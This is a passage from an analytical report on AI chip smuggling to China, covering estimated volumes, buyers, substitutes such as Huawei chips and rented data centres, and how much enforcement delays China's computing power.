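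They forecast that smugglers could bring in 5,500 chips in 2025 if they aimed for large volumes and governments took no new measures. They were 95 per cent confident that the number would be between 150 and 200,000, and put the chance of passing 25,000 at about 20 per cent. Later central estimates for 2025 exceed the top of that range, at 216,000 chips from ChinaTalk and 280,000 from Epoch AI. Even Epoch AI's lowest figure, 110,000, is more than four times 25,000.

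The comparison is less certain for 2024. CNAS's central estimate of 136,000 chips is well over 25,000, but its range starts at 17,000. In addition, some of those chips were A100s, which were no longer among the two latest generations once Nvidia began shipping the B200.

A threshold in chips also becomes outdated as chips improve:

| H100-equivalents | What they correspond to |
|---|---|
| About 1.3 | Four A100s, as in one Chinese state institute's contract |
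| About 760 | The most a data centre can supply to Chinese companies before the November 2026 licence rule applies |
| 2,400 | The $120 million order that CNAS described |
| About 8,000 | 25,000 A100s, the estimated number used to train GPT-4 |
| About 62,500 | 25,000 B200s |
| 660,000 | All chips smuggled by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate |

About 420 servers with B200s would now match the computing power of GPT-4's training cluster. The servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks in spring 2025 would have been enough for three such clusters if they all held B200s. But developers now train their best models with far more computing power. Epoch AI compares its figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents to all the computing power that the American developer xAI owned at the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory that received 25,000 B200s a year would add only about a tenth of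 that amount annually, so it probably couldn't keep up with the American leaders on smuggled chips alone.

To bring smuggling down from 280,000 chips a year to 25,000, governments would have to cut it by 91 per cent, far more than the known seizures have achieved.

Preventing one large secret cluster may be easier than stopping small shipments. ChinaTalk once estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for large training runs. The statistics are plausible, since 5,000 inspections of one randomly chosen chip each would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if only one in about 2,200 were missing. But the inspectors would need a central register like the one Avellar and Grunewald suggest, and would have to distinguish smuggling from poor record-keeping.

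### What Chinese buyers did with the chips

Few Chinese developers have said what they did with smuggled chips, and a company that admitted using them would risk US sanctions. The known buyers are varied. An electrical appliance company was behind the order for 2,400 H100s, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. C4ADS found that most of the universities and research institutes that bought restricted chips had ties to China's government and defence industry. These records don't show which models were trained on the chips.

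There is also little direct evidence of delay. Costello's study of Chinese military purchasing found shortages, and the price of B300 servers shows that companies could not get as many as they wanted in late 2026. Neither shows how many months late a particular model was. A developer that lacked chips might have trained a smaller model on time, or trained its best model as planned and then served fewer customers. In both cases the controls would have reduced what the developer could do, but no delay would have been visible.

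Chinese developers use domestic chips for some of the work. Huawei's Ascend 950PR supports inference for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, according to AI Central, a newsletter. A developer that uses domestic chips to answer users' questions can keep more of its Nvidia chips, whether legally bought or smuggled, for training.

### What buyers can use instead

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. Nobody has published a reliable total for 2026, but Megaspeed gives some idea of the possible scale. McGuire writes that Megaspeed secured Alibaba as its main customer although it had no experience of running data centres and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia later counted the equivalent of 86,000 chips for Megaspeed. If Chinese customers used all of them, the company would have supplied more chips than smugglers delivered in an average quarter of 2025.

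The November 2026 rule should make renting on this scale much harder. Morrison Foerster says that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Data centres that work as one system count together towards the threshold. Marinero (2026), in *NVIDIA AI Chips And The Two Corridors That Remain Open*, expects that smaller arrangements may survive. Thirty unconnected data centres could each supply 700 H100s without reaching the threshold. Together, these 21,000 chips could serve many users, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model.

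Of the substitutes for smuggled chips, those made in China are the hardest for the United States to restrict. Huawei aimed to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PRs by the end of 2026 and expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to AI Central. If each Ascend did half the work of an H100, meeting the target would provide 375,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the estimated 480,000 that smugglers delivered in 2025. However, Huawei may produce fewer working chips than it aims to, and developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia hardware. Huawei also depends on the Chinese chip maker SMIC, which planned to double its capacity for making such chips in 2026.

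Licensed sales have been large but unreliable. By April 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips, which would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, slightly more than smugglers delivered in an average quarter of 2025. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left the revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

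Beijing can limit licensed sales even when Washington allows them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the Chinese government can approve imports selectively, or require companies to buy domestic chips as well. The government has an interest in steering customers to Huawei, while Chinese AI developers want the best hardware they can get. If Beijing refuses a company's request to import chips legally, a smuggler can still supply them.

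### How substitutes change the gain from enforcement

If buyers have good substitutes, fewer of them will pay a high price for smuggled chips. Enforcement can then reduce smuggling more easily, but it does less to reduce China's computing power. For example, if the authorities stop 200,000 H100-equivalents and buyers make up 60 per cent of the loss with Huawei chips and rented servers, China loses the use of only 80,000.

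The loss can also be expressed as a delay. If China's computing power doubles every T months, removing a share f of it sets the country back by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Without them, China would have reached the same level about seven months later, assuming the total doubles every year. If companies had replaced half of the smuggled chips with something else, the delay would have been about three months. If the total doubled twice as fast, both delays would be half as long.

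Enforcement cannot recover most of the chips already smuggled, but it could stop future shipments. Suppose China's computing power doubles in 2026 and smugglers supply the 200,000 H100-equivalents that The Substrate forecasts for that year. Stopping every one would delay China by less than a month, and stopping half would delay it by about two weeks, even if buyers found no substitutes. If smugglers instead supplied a third of the new computing power, stopping them completely would delay China by about three months.

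These are national averages, and a single company could lose much more. A laboratory that needed 20,000 matching B200s for a training run might have to wait until it found another supplier, while a company that only ran trained models could switch to Huawei chips. McGuire's argument about encryption depends mainly on the few leading laboratories. Enforcement against large orders of the newest chips would therefore probably serve his aim better than the same number of seizures spread across universities and small resellers.

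The United States can also reduce smuggling by licensing the sale of more substitutes, but this gives up part of what enforcement is supposed to gain. An H200 performs calculations about as fast as an H100, so 80,000 licensed H200s add roughly as much to China's computing power as 80,000 smuggled H100s. With licensed chips, the US government learns who bought them, and the January rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen remote users. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that officials will find such conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

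The new limits on renting chips and the end of Nvidia's licensed sales remove substitutes for smuggled chips. This makes each smuggled chip more valuable to a Chinese developer, so intercepting one achieves more. It also lets smugglers charge more, which gives them a stronger reason to find another supplier.
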